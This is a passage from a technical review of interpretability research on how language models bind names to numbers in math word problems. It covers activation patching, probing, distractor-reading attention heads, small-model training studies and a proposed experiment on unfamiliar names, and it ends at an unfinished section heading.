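To find out why a model fails a word problem, researchers need to know what it is working on at each layer. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separates forming the right expression from calculating its value. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models were better at writing the expression than at calculating it. Allowing written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), improved their calculation by an average of 58.7 points, but their ability to write an expression with letters by only 6.7.

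They then looked for the two stages inside Llama-3-8B, using simple problems that the model answered without writing out steps. In one experiment they copied activations from the last token of a problem that required 5 + 3 into a problem that required 11 − 7.

- At layers 13 and 14, the model became more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7. The patch had carried over the addition but not the numbers.
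- From layer 15, the answer 8 gained ground because the patch now carried the 5 and the 3 as well.
- By layer 18, the patch had carried over the whole calculation, and the model answered 8.

The experiment also worked with letters. Activations from a problem whose answer was x − y made the model subtract and answer 2 in a problem that called for 5 + 3. So the model represents the operation separately from the numbers, at least in problems this short.

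An ownership error does not belong clearly to either stage. In another of their problems, Paco has x salty cookies and y sweet ones, and he eats z sweet ones and u salty ones. The number of salty cookies left is x − u. A model that wrote x − z would be right to subtract but would use the number of sweet cookies eaten, and a test of expressions would record only a failure to form the right expression.

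Qu and Gomes refine this account with four stages they identified in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The table applies these stages to the problem about Ana and Ben.

| Stage | Complete by layer | What the model has worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Someone has x, receives y, then doubles the total |
| Operation planning | 36 | (x + y) × 2 |
| Operand binding | 40 | x = 5 and y = 3 |
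| Computation | 80 | 16 |

Operand binding differs from variable binding as the hypothesis uses the term. To put 5 into the slot for x, the model needs a link between Ben and 5. It could form that link much earlier, while processing "Ben has 5", and operand binding would then only use it. If the model had linked Ben to Ana's 12 instead, operand binding could work perfectly and still produce (12 + 3) × 2.

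### How they found the boundaries

Qu and Gomes compared activations at the position just before the answer, across 1,200 problems that the model solved without writing out steps. At layers 22 and 36, activations for problems from different templates became less similar, while those for versions of the same template stayed similar, so the model was apparently distinguishing kinds of problem. At layer 40, activations for versions of the same template also became less similar, as expected if the model was bringing in their different numbers. Similarity fell again at layer 80, both between templates and within them.

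They also trained probes to detect particular words and numbers at that position. Accuracy for entity words such as "Janet" and "ducks" fell from 0.78 to 0.53 by layer 22, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy for the numbers in the calculation jumped to 0.77 at layer 40, and accuracy for the final answer reached 0.93 at layer 80. They could not train a probe for the plan because many different formulas can express the same plan, so the interpretation of layer 36 depends on patching.

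The drop in entity words might suggest that names stop mattering after layer 22. But the probes read only the position just before the answer. The word "Ben" still has activations at its own position, and later layers can look them up there. Three of the researchers' other results also suggest caution:

- When the model was about to write out its reasoning, probe accuracy for entity words fell only to 0.68, then rose again at layer 40. The model needs the names to write its solution.
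- On SVAMP, another collection of word problems, the reported drop is for "decorative" entities, which are not attached to a quantity in the calculation. Ben is attached to one.
- On questions about family relationships, names that formed part of the reasoning became detectable at layer 39. Names can therefore enter the answer position late when the task calls for them.

The probes also cover an unusual set of problems. The stages come from problems that Llama-3.3-70B could solve without written steps, which made up only 24.1 percent of GSM-Symbolic.

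### The patching measure

Qu and Gomes measured a patch's effect using a number called ρ (rho). A patch copies activations from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient.

```
ρ = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)
```

Each term is the log-probability the model gives to a chosen answer, usually the correct one. Suppose this log-probability is −4 in a failed run, −0.5 in a successful run and −1.2 after patching. Then ρ is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8, so the patch closed 80 percent of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the log-probability after patching matched the donor run's.

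In the main experiments they replaced the activations of the entire question at one layer and let the model write its solution. If the relevant information has not yet reached later tokens by that layer, the patch still changes the answer and ρ is high. Once the information has reached them, the patch comes too late and ρ falls. The layer where ρ falls therefore shows roughly where the information moves from the question to later tokens.

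They ran the experiment on three kinds of pairs.

| Difference between the two problems | ρ before the fall | ρ after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| One needs an extra operation | 1.00 before layer 22 | 0.21 at layer 36 |
| The numbers differ | 0.62 at layer 39 | 0.26 at layer 40 |
| One has a NoOp clause, the other neutral filler | 1.00 through layer 22 | 0.10 by layer 36 |

The last row covers 346 cases in which the model solved the problem with filler but failed it with a NoOp clause. The fall occurred in the same layers as the fall for an extra operation, before the sharp drop for different numbers. Qu and Gomes conclude that NoOp clauses corrupt the plan. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B showed the same pattern, though their stages ended at different layers.

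Patching had almost stopped working by layer 36. This is good evidence against one kind of binding error, in which the model plans correctly but then picks up a distractor's number during operand binding. If that were the error, replacing the question at layer 37, 38 or 39 should still have helped, because the model had not finished reading the numbers by then.

### Heads that read the distractor

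Qu and Gomes then looked for the attention heads responsible. They took the 720 failures in which the model had used the NoOp clause's number, and found the sentence in each solution where it first did so. For each head, they calculated how much its attention to the clause raised or lowered the probability of starting that sentence. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads raised the probability and 134 lowered it.

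They tested these heads by switching them off on problems that the model normally solves and by doubling their output on NoOp problems that it had failed.

| Heads | Still solved after switching off | NoOp failures recovered by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 134 pushing against the distractor | 47% | 51% |
| 163 pushing towards it | 6% | 33% |
| All 297 | 2% | 45% |
| 135 random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |
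| 297 random heads from other layers | 98% | not reported |

The heads are important for solving word problems, since switching off the same number of random heads did almost no harm. Two annotators classified 60 failures from each set without knowing which heads were off. With all 297 heads off, 91 percent of the failures were planning errors, in which the model interpreted the problem correctly but used wrong operations or left out necessary ones, compared with 10 percent with random heads off.

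A problem about fog covering a city shows the difference. The fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles, and the city is 42 miles across, so the correct answer is 5,572 minutes. With random heads turned off, the model planned correctly but made a small arithmetic error and answered 5,570. With the planning heads turned off, it worked out the time per mile but then gave 398 minutes as the time for the whole city.

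If these heads mainly kept track of owners, switching them off should have led the model to misread who had what. But the annotators found few failures other than planning errors. However, they labelled failures that the researchers had caused by switching heads off on problems without distractors, not the original NoOp failures. The labels therefore support the description of the heads better than they support the diagnosis of the NoOp failures.

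Doubling gives less clear evidence. Doubling random heads recovered 19 percent of the failures, more than any of the targeted repairs that Han and colleagues tried on their own models (the best recovered 12.2 percent). In some NoOp failures, too, the model must have come close to answering correctly. Doubling the heads that push towards the distractor recovered 33 percent, although one might expect it to make matters worse. Qu and Gomes explain that doubling strengthens everything a head does throughout the solution, including useful work unrelated to the distractor.

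The recovery was also much weaker in the other two models. Boosting the better set of heads recovered 37 percent of failures in Gemma, compared with 22 percent for random heads. In Qwen the figures were 26 and 21 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Switching the heads off severely impaired both models, so the evidence that planning heads exist is stronger than the evidence that boosting them fixes distraction.

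*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a related pattern in simple arithmetic problems with added distractors, where models paid more attention to the distractor when they answered wrongly. But attention alone does not distinguish a planning error from a binding error, because a model has to attend to the distractor to make either.

### Could an earlier binding error cause the same pattern?

The patching results do not rule out a binding error before layer 22. If the model has wrongly linked Carl's 7 pens to Ben by layer 15, the error is stored in the question's activations. Replacing the whole question at layer 20 would remove the error and rescue the answer. By layer 36, later tokens may already have used the wrong link to form the plan, so the same replacement would not rescue the answer. In that case, ρ would start near 1 and fall between layers 22 and 36, as it did for the NoOp failures.

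Qu and Gomes argue that an error in the first stage would have shown up at or before layer 22. But a patch at layer 20 brings in the results of all the donor's earlier layers, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out. The patch can therefore repair an error without showing where the error began.

The layers where models use ownership links also overlap with the planning stage. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-70B, an earlier model that also has 80 layers, on stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. In layers 33 to 38, patching the information at each drink's position that links it to a character and container affected the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found positional and lexical binding information at the entities' positions in layers 12 to 19 of 26 (about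 46 to 73 percent of the way through the model). Planning in Gemma-2-9B runs from about 26 to 64 percent.

The match is not exact. If the Llama-3-70B result carries over to word problems, replacing the question at layer 36 should still correct some ownership errors, because the model uses those links until layer 38. In the NoOp failures, ρ had already fallen to 0.10 at that layer. This is some evidence against ownership errors, but not strong evidence, because the two-layer gap is between different models on different tasks.

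The choice of cases also makes ownership errors less likely to appear. The filler contained the same numbers as the NoOp clause, and the researchers kept only problems that the model solved with the filler. If an extra number was enough to confuse the model about who had what, the model would often have failed with the filler too, and the problem would have been excluded. The researchers repeated the experiment with filler that had no numbers, which avoids this filter, and found the same fall between layers 22 and 36. This makes the result more convincing, but the experiment still cannot distinguish a bad plan from an early ownership error that the model then used in its plan.

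NoOp clauses lowered accuracy far more than filler containing the same numbers did, and this gap, rather than the layer results, is the strongest evidence for a planning error. Early confusion about who owns what could explain some of the failures, but that confusion would have to depend on the clause suggesting an operation. A corrupted plan explains that dependence more simply.

So binding errors are probably not the main cause of NoOp failures, which weakens the part of the hypothesis about distractors. The part about names is still open, because Qu and Gomes did not compare familiar names with unfamiliar ones, and Han and colleagues did not establish what kind of error the new names caused. Neither group patched failures caused by a sentence such as "Carl has 7 pens", which makes a binding error much more likely because it adds another owner without suggesting any operation.

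## Training small models to see when binding extends to new tokens

Researchers rarely know how often a particular name appeared in a large language model's training data, or in what roles. If they train a small model from scratch, they can choose which tokens appear in its training data and in which roles, then test it on new tokens or roles.

### Swapping abstract roles

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb trained models of about 90 million parameters to complete patterns that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB. Under ABA, "Ana Ben Ana Carl Dora" should be followed by Carl, because the third word repeats the first. Under ABB, "Ana Ben Ben Carl Dora" should be followed by Dora, because the third word repeats the second. The actual problems used arbitrary tokens instead of names, in a new combination each time.

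Li and Webb tested whether a model represents the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them. They averaged its activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA problems and over 1,000 ABB problems built from the same tokens, so the two averages differ only in the role. On a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average from the activations at the third token and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. The prompt still contains "Ana Ben Ana", but a model that uses abstract roles should now answer Dora instead of Carl.

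The flip rate is the share of problems in which the answer changes as predicted. A high flip rate is good here, unlike in renaming tests, because it means the same role vector works for any token. The table shows how the rate depended on the training data.

| What varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training problems | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
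| Number of tokens | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | near 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Roles of each token | near 0% if always the same | 98% if free to vary |
| Entity-attribute task: roles of each token | 44% if always the same | 100% if free to vary |
| Entity-attribute task: number of tokens | 23% with 5 | near 100% with more |

(The ten rules also used patterns of five tokens instead of three, so the longer patterns may have contributed to that increase.)

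The results for fixed roles are the most relevant to the hypothesis. Half of the tokens appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B, so a model no longer had to compare tokens. It could look at the third token alone and copy Carl's position if it was an A token, or Dora's if it was a B token. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind stayed near ceiling, but the flip rate was almost 0.

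Li and Webb then swapped the roles of the A and B tokens. Models that had learned fixed roles for 100 tokens failed. Models with larger vocabularies still succeeded, even when each token had appeared in only one role during training. This is likely because memorising the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare three tokens.

A low flip rate can also be temporary. With 50 tokens, the usual 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0 percent when its accuracy converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A smaller model, with two layers and half a million parameters, had already reached 96 percent when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that it had too little capacity for the shortcut. The 12-layer model's delay may also explain why the flip rate in the table is 98 percent for tokens with free roles but only 5 percent for 100 tokens,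 if the first figure comes from a larger vocabulary or a later stage of training.

The network's design mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of transformers that seemed useful for handling abstract roles, and the flip rate stayed at 90 percent or higher. A plain network without attention reached 100 percent, though it took about twice as many steps to learn the task.

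### Linking entities to attributes

The second task was closer to a word problem. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model had to answer "tall". Li and Webb found that the model used tags similar to the binding IDs in pretrained models. They then tried to swap the tags at the final name. When some tokens were always entities and the others always attributes, the swap worked in only 44 percent of cases.

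Ordinary word problems have the same kind of separation, since Ana is always an owner and 12 is always a quantity. The 44 percent is not necessarily worrying for large models, though, because Li and Webb do not report that the models behind this figure made more mistakes on the task. Those models may have used another method that works just as well unless a name appears as an attribute, which rarely happens in a word problem.

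### Following assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs with 16 assignments and a final question. To find z in a program that contains `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the model has to go from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8.

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
```

The other lines formed distractor chains, some of which branched off from the right one. The model learned in three stages:

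1. It guessed among the digits and was right about 12 percent of the time.
2. It learned to give the number from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 percent because long chains tended to start there.
3. It learned to follow the chains and reached 99.9 percent.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, suggest that binding comes late because attention early in training goes mostly to common symbols such as "=", and a variable that gets almost no attention has almost no influence on how training adjusts that attention.

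The finished model handled pairs of variables and numbers that Wu and colleagues had left out of training. It also followed chains of up to 13 steps, although the training programs had no more than four. But it still used the shortcut from the second stage, and when the answer was on the first line, it often sent that number straight to the end of the program without following the chain. This worked for programs of the usual length but failed for those with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. Program length made little difference when the answer was on a later line.

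A model can therefore have a general binding mechanism and still use a shortcut on problems that resemble its training data. Something similar could happen with word problems, where changing the names might expose a shortcut even though the model can bind the new names.

In early experiments with simpler programs, models could solve the task without binding, for example by picking the number at the start of the longest chain. To prevent such shortcuts, Wu and colleagues included several long chains in each program.

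### Binding combined with arithmetic

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to look up the values of variables and add numbers. Given c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, for example, it might have to work out b + 19. The sums are modulo 59, so they start again from 0 after 58. Training left out about 30 percent of the possible sums, and some of the 12 variables never appeared in one of the two positions in a sum.

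The finished model solved 99.6 percent of problems with variables in new positions and 99.4 percent of those with new sums. It used the same addition circuit whether the numbers were written in the sum or came from variables. If such a model looked up the wrong number, it would add correctly but get a wrong answer, much like the answer of 30 to the problem about Ana and Ben.

The model learned to add plain numbers first and to look up variables later, with a sudden improvement after about 5,300 steps. For roughly another 9,000 steps, it failed completely when b was in a position where it had never appeared in training. The model gave b less attention than the other variables and did not find the number assigned to it. In a second training run, k lagged behind instead.

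This is very close to the failure the hypothesis describes. The model's arithmetic was sound and it could bind other names, but binding failed when b appeared in an unfamiliar role. The failure disappeared with further training, even though that training included no examples of b in that position. The model had apparently learned a method from the other variables that eventually extended to b.

Exoo and colleagues found that models extend binding to new tokens only if the training data includes enough examples of binding. Sums of two variables had to be at least a fifth as common as sums of two plain numbers.

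### Tokens that never appeared in training

Most of these tests put familiar tokens in new roles or combinations. In one exception, Li and Webb trained a model on 200 problems, their smallest training set. Those problems could contain at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens, so most of the tokens in the test must have been new to it, and the model failed.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) studied new tokens directly in *To See the Unseen*. They trained small transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", with up to 40 rules, and had the models write out their reasoning. The training problems used between 150 and 9,600 different symbols and left out another 100 tokens entirely.

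Standard transformers did well with familiar symbols but failed if even one was new. They had learned never to write the unseen tokens, and in one problem this led a model to replace an unseen symbol with a familiar word. The word "enchanting" implied the unseen symbol, but the model wrote that it implied "ugliest" and then concluded that the unseen symbol was false.

The proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that transformers can learn to reason with new symbols does not rule this out. It covers tasks where the answer is a number computed from a pattern of symbols, and they also showed that writing an unseen symbol is considerably harder.

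Lazić and colleagues made copying easier by giving the model a direct route from the input tokens to its output. When trained on 9,600 symbols, the model could then handle one new symbol in a problem. With 600 or 2,400 training symbols, it could do this early in training but later lost the ability. When every symbol in a problem was new, the model failed however many symbols it had trained on.

One cause is that the vectors for unseen tokens become nearly identical. Training pushes them all in the same direction, because none of them is ever the right output, while weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step, wears away their differences. For the distance between two such vectors, Lazić and colleagues proved that after each step

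```
new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance
```

Here η is the training step size, λ is the weight decay strength, r is the maximum length of the vector that the network compares with each token's vector, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either unseen token on any training example. Once the model has learned that these tokens never occur, p is close to 0 and the distance shrinks. If ηλ were 0.001, for example, less than 1 percent of the distance would remain after 5,000 steps. The proof assumes a simpler training method than most models use, but the vectors also became very similar in experiments with a standard method, even without weight decay.

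This resembles the toy example in which Ben's vector overlaps with Ana's, except that here the overlap is almost complete. Lazić and colleagues prevented it by keeping the vectors at their random starting values or by resetting them every 100 steps. Either method, combined with the copying route and enough different symbols, let models solve problems in which every symbol was new. Varied data helps, but it is not always enough for completely unseen tokens.

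### When longer training makes things worse

Li and Webb's models improved with further training, but Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found that further training eventually made models worse at handling new tokens. They took sentences such as "The dog is happy", replaced "dog" and "happy" with random vectors, and tested whether a classifier could identify the noun from a model's activations. The classifier's accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance, even though position in the sentence is enough to identify the noun.

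The two results are compatible because Li and Webb's tokens kept appearing throughout training, whereas the random vectors were new to the model. As training goes on, a model can store more about each familiar word in its vector and rely less on the surrounding sentence. A new vector lacks that stored information.

Anand and colleagues also trained small models on data where, as in real text, some tokens were much more common than others. With ordinary training, the models did poorly on the rarest tokens. When the researchers periodically reset the token vectors early in training, the models did almost perfectly on the rarest tokens and could still use what they had memorised about common ones. The task was again to tell nouns from adjectives, so this is only indirect evidence about binding.

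### Evidence from pretrained models

Large language models train on far more varied text than these small models, so they should be less likely to tie roles to particular tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for abstract roles in 13 pretrained models, using the ABA and ABB rules with random tokens such as "iac" and "ilege". After two examples, Llama-3.1-70B completed 95 percent of the patterns correctly.

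The researchers used activation patching to identify three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers mark a token as A or B by comparing it with the tokens before it. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers retrieve the token that has that role. Disabling heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling other heads did so only when almost all of them were disabled. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had the three groups, but the older GPT-2 models, which did poorly on the task, showed no clear sign of the early-layer group.

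Yang, Campbell and colleagues also trained a classifier to read the rule from the outputs of the early and middle heads. When tested on problems with completely different tokens, it was right more than 98 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that large models can represent roles independently of the token. But the heads' outputs also contained some information about the tokens, so a name could still influence later steps.

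The patching experiments used only problems that the model answered correctly and did not compare common tokens with rare ones, so they show how the model succeeds but not whether rare tokens caused some of the 5 percent of failures. A failure might also mean that the model has the mechanism but does not use it fully. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel found the same three stages in models that had seen too few examples to do well. Copying in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17 to 88 percent.

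Li and Webb's small models developed only the first of the three groups and applied the rule differently. Their results on data diversity may therefore not fully apply to large models.

### Names with little training data

Training data can be varied overall and still contain very few examples of a particular name. Li and Webb changed the number of tokens but kept them about equally common, whereas real names range from very common to almost absent.

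For a rare name that is a single token, the main risk is a poorly trained vector. The Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their makers reserved but never used. Lazić and colleagues measured the similarity between these tokens' vectors, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.78 in the 1B model and 0.24 in the 27B model, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for ordinary tokens. When they trained the 1B model on logic problems, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90 percent accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters. Larger models seem less affected, and even a rare name gets some training, unlike these tokens.

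Invented names such as Ovrik and Teblun avoid this problem because they split into familiar fragments. Lazić and colleagues tested whether models can handle new combinations of familiar tokens by training small models on made-up words in which each letter was a token. The models did well with new words of the lengths they had trained on, but worse with words one letter longer, which they sometimes cut short. Models trained on words of up to four or five letters also did worse on these longer words when two of them began with the same letters. These results suggest that a name's length and its similarity to other names may matter more than whether the model has seen it before.

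A rare name will also have appeared in fewer roles. A common name has probably appeared many thousands of times as giver and receiver, and as first and last in a list, while Nebuchadnezzar has mostly appeared as a king. The results for b suggest that a model can learn to use a name in a role it never filled in training if other names fill that role often enough, but b was otherwise as common as the other names. None of these experiments measured how well a large model can do this with a name that appeared only a few times in its training data.

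## An experiment that would test the explanation

Researchers could measure this by giving a large model the same problems with familiar and unfamiliar names and comparing what happens inside it. The experiment proposed below combines methods from published studies and has no results yet.

### The problems and the names

The version of the Ana and Ben problem in which Carl owns 11 pens is a good starting point, because the type of error can be identified from the wrong answer. An answer of 30 means that the model used Ana's starting number of pens for Ben, and 28 means that it used Carl's. An answer of 27 or 38 means that it added Carl's pens to Ben's, and 4, 10 or 13 means that it mishandled the transfer or its timing.

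A program could generate thousands of stories like this one, rejecting any set of numbers for which two different mistakes give the same answer. Each story would appear in several versions, with the same numbers but different names. The stories would be new, so a model could not have memorised them. Some should have as many as 20 owners and ask about people in the middle of the list, where retrieval by position is least reliable. Strong models would solve nearly all the two-person stories, so those would reveal little about the effect of names.

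The names should vary independently in familiarity and number of tokens, to separate their effects. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewords test questions, usually made a question longer, but swapping in easily confused words flipped one answer while the question stayed at 20 tokens.

Rare single-token names will be hard to find, so the most useful comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar names that each split into two or three tokens. For models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, researchers could count how often each name appears in that data, overall and in arithmetic problems.

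Two other differences could distort the results. Look-alike names did the most harm in code, so the names within a story should share no fragments. The pronoun in "what he has" also helps identify Ben, which is usually a man's name, but not Teblun, which has no familiar gender, so the stories should repeat names instead of using pronouns.

### Counting errors

Each story also needs a second version that replaces Ana and Ben with two other common names. This gives a baseline for how often answers change when the names change but are still familiar. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 stories.

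| Change of names | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to familiar | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Familiar to unfamiliar | 110 | 50 | 60 |

Here unfamiliarity accounts for a loss of 55 correct answers per 1,000, or 5.5 percentage points. A study that counted only answers that changed from right to wrong, with no baseline, would have reported a loss of 11 points.

The main outcome would be whether the model used the wrong owner's number. A mixed-effects model, which allows for stories of different difficulty, could analyse it:

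```
WrongOwner ~ Familiarity * Tokens
           + (1 + Familiarity | Story) + (1 | Names)
```

The first line estimates the effects of familiarity and token count, and whether the effect of each depends on the other. The "Story" term also lets the effect of unfamiliar names vary between stories, and the "Names" term keeps one awkward name from producing the whole effect.

For the repair experiments, researchers would choose stories that the model usually solves with familiar names and usually fails with unfamiliar ones. They should then rerun those stories before patching, because some will have met the criterion by luck.

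### Restoring a familiar name

The first intervention is to run the model again on the story about Ovrik and Teblun, replacing the activations at their names with those from the story about Ana and Ben, one layer at a time. The replacement must cover every mention, including the one in the question, because otherwise the question would still refer to Teblun while the story referred to Ben. It should also cover the token after each name, which carries binding information too.

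Before the first layer, this patch should rescue nearly every failure unless the tokens are misaligned. At later layers, a rescue could have several causes, and changing the source of the activations would help to separate them:

- Another pair of familiar names should work about as well as Ana and Ben if familiarity is what matters.
- Another pair of unfamiliar names should not help, unless the trouble lies with something particular to Ovrik or Teblun.
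- A story in which Ben starts with 6 pens shows whether the patch carries more than a name. An answer of 16 means that it restored the name, and 18 means that it brought the other story's number along.

Patching one token away from the name is also informative. *Context Is King* (2026) found with this control that the misplaced patch still changed the answer in the first fifth of the layers. By about 45 percent of the way through, only a patch at the entity changed the answer. The paper interprets this as a change from storing who the entity is to storing what it is linked to, although the test covered only two layers of one model. If unfamiliar names disrupt binding, they might delay or prevent this change.

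### Borrowing binding IDs from familiar names

The next intervention tests whether unfamiliar names receive the same binding IDs as familiar ones. Following Feng and Steinhardt, researchers would use many familiar names to estimate the difference between the first and second IDs, then apply that difference to swap the IDs of Ovrik and Teblun.

The swap is best tested before any pens change hands. In "Ovrik has 12 pens and Teblun has 5", a successful swap would change the model's answer about Teblun from 5 to 12. If the swap works as often as it does for familiar names, the two kinds of name share a tagging system. If it fails, the researchers should repeat it with a difference estimated from unfamiliar names, because those names may have separate tags.

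Tags could also point in the right directions but lie too close together. If so, pushing them apart along the same direction should reduce wrong-owner answers in the full problem. Adding random vectors of the same length would test whether any push has this effect. Feng and Steinhardt also kept the activations of later names and attributes fixed during their edits. Otherwise, changing Ovrik's tag could alter how the model processes Teblun, and the result would not isolate the effect of Ovrik's tag.

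### Measuring how the model finds a number

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' design for separating positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval can also be used with problems about pens. In one text, Ovrik has 4 pens, Teblun 7, Zasmek 9 and Quindar 12, and the question is about Quindar. In another, Teblun has 4, Ovrik 9, Zasmek 7 and Quindar 12, and the question is about Ovrik. If the last token's activations are copied from the second text into the first just before retrieval, the model should answer 7 if it uses position, 4 if it uses the name and 9 if it uses a pointer to the number. An answer of 12 would mean that the copying had no effect.

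Repeating this for each type of name would show whether unfamiliar names reduce lexical retrieval. The arrangements must be the same for every type, because the mechanisms affect one another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the lexical mechanism contributed more when its target was close to the positional target and less when it was close to the reflexive target.

The full analysis used 150 patches for each of 8,000 combinations of positions in a list of 20, or 1.2 million in all. A list of seven has 343 combinations, so it would need about 51,000 patches for each type of name.

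### Patching at the planning and operand-binding layers

The last intervention copies activations only at the final position, just before the answer. Qu and Gomes did this in Llama-3.3-70B while the model answered without writing out its steps. When the two problems differed only in their numbers, the patch had 12 percent of its possible effect at layer 39 and 48 percent at layer 40, where operand binding takes place. In failures caused by a NoOp clause, the effect had already reached 52 percent at layer 36, the end of operation planning.

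When the model fails a story about Ovrik and Teblun, a patch at layer 36 from the version with familiar names supplies a good plan, but the model must still fetch the numbers from the text with the unfamiliar names. If a bad plan caused the failure, this patch should correct the answer. If the model planned correctly but fetched the wrong person's number, the answer should begin to recover only with a patch at layer 40, which also supplies the numbers.

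A patch at layer 36 would also repair any early mix-up of owners that had already entered the plan, so researchers should analyse answers of 30 and 28 separately from answers of 4, 10 and 13. They would also have to locate the stages again in each model, using familiar names, and disregard correct answers restored by patching the last layers, where the patch supplies the finished answer.

### Aligning names of different lengths

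The last two interventions avoid the alignment problem because they patch only the final token. For the others, the simplest solution is to take activations from familiar names with the same number of tokens, which is another reason to include familiar names that split into multiple tokens.

When lengths differ, researchers can match tokens by role. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) groups neighbouring tokens into spans, so that "Black Plague" in one sentence corresponds to "war" in another. This matching does not determine how to replace three vectors with one. One option is to copy Ben's vector to the last fragment of "Teblun" and stop later tokens from attending to the earlier fragments. Applying the same procedure to a familiar multi-token name would show whether the procedure itself harms performance.

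Moving a vector to a different position is less of a problem than it may seem. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most current models add position information inside the attention heads, not to the residual stream. These models therefore treat a copied vector as belonging to its new position.

### What each explanation predicts

"Same" in this table means the same result as with familiar names.

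| Explanation | Answers | Patching the names | Binding IDs | Retrieval | Final-position patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar names weaken binding | More 30s and 28s at equal token count | Any familiar names help | Swaps fail more often, or stronger tags help | Less lexical, more neighbours' numbers | Helps from operand binding, or earlier if the plan used the wrong owner |
| Long names cause errors | Errors follow token count | Shorter names help | Same at equal length | Same at equal length | Depends on the error |
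| Weak arithmetic | As many slips with any name | Little effect | Same | Same | Helps only during computation |
| Faulty planning | More 4s, 10s and 13s | Helps if the name upset the plan | Same | Same | Helps by the end of planning |
| Misleading meanings | Errors with "April", few with invented names | Any neutral names help | Same | Same | Usually helps by the end of planning |
| Sensitivity to format | Familiar renaming does as much harm | Unrelated patches help as often | Random vectors help as often | No consistent change | No consistent layer |
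| Memorised problems | No effect in new stories | Nothing to repair | Same | Same | Nothing to repair |
| Chance | Equal flips both ways | No better than a rerun | Same | Same | No better than a rerun |

If a model gave no more wrong-owner answers with unfamiliar names than with familiar names of the same length, even in stories with many owners, that result would refute the binding hypothesis for that model. If unfamiliar names still lowered its accuracy, they would be doing so in some way other than by disrupting binding.

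A statistically insignificant difference would not rule out an effect, since a small study could easily miss a real one. The researchers should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, such as one percentage point, and require the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie within that distance of zero. If about 5 percent of all answers named the wrong owner, this would take roughly 3,650 unrelated stories with each type of name. Using the same stories for both types could lower that number, while building many stories from one template would raise it.

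Testing the claim about distractors requires a separate count. If Carl's presence disrupts binding, the model should answer 28 more often than it would by chance. If only 27 and 38 become more common, that would suggest faulty planning instead.

### Circuit tracing

Patching tests places that researchers have already chosen, while circuit tracing can suggest new ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a substitute for a model's MLPs, the parts that compute within one token position. The substitute is made up of features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Most features are inactive on any given text. For an 18-layer model, the largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original model in half of the test cases.

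To study a single prompt more exactly, they add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the model, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections and the possible outputs. Each link has a strength:

```
effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t
```

If a feature for "doubling" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for "say 16", it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The researchers then remove the least influential nodes, which typically makes a graph ten times smaller and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. An open-source program, *circuit-tracer*, builds these graphs and lets users change a feature to see whether the output responds as the graph implies.

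Two graphs of the same problem, one with Ben and one with Teblun, could show whether the features for adding and doubling are the same in both, and whether the 12 feeds into the answer where the 5 should. They could also reveal features that a familiar name activates and an unfamiliar one does not. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar difference between Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", where features for known people suppressed features for being unable to answer. A graph of one prompt would not show this suppression, since it includes only active features.

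An unfamiliar name may also produce a worse graph. In the graph for a request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were corrections, which have no interpretation and no traceable cause. If the nodes at the fragments of "Teblun" were also nearly all corrections, the two graphs would differ partly because the substitute fits the text with the unfamiliar name less well.

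### Explaining attention

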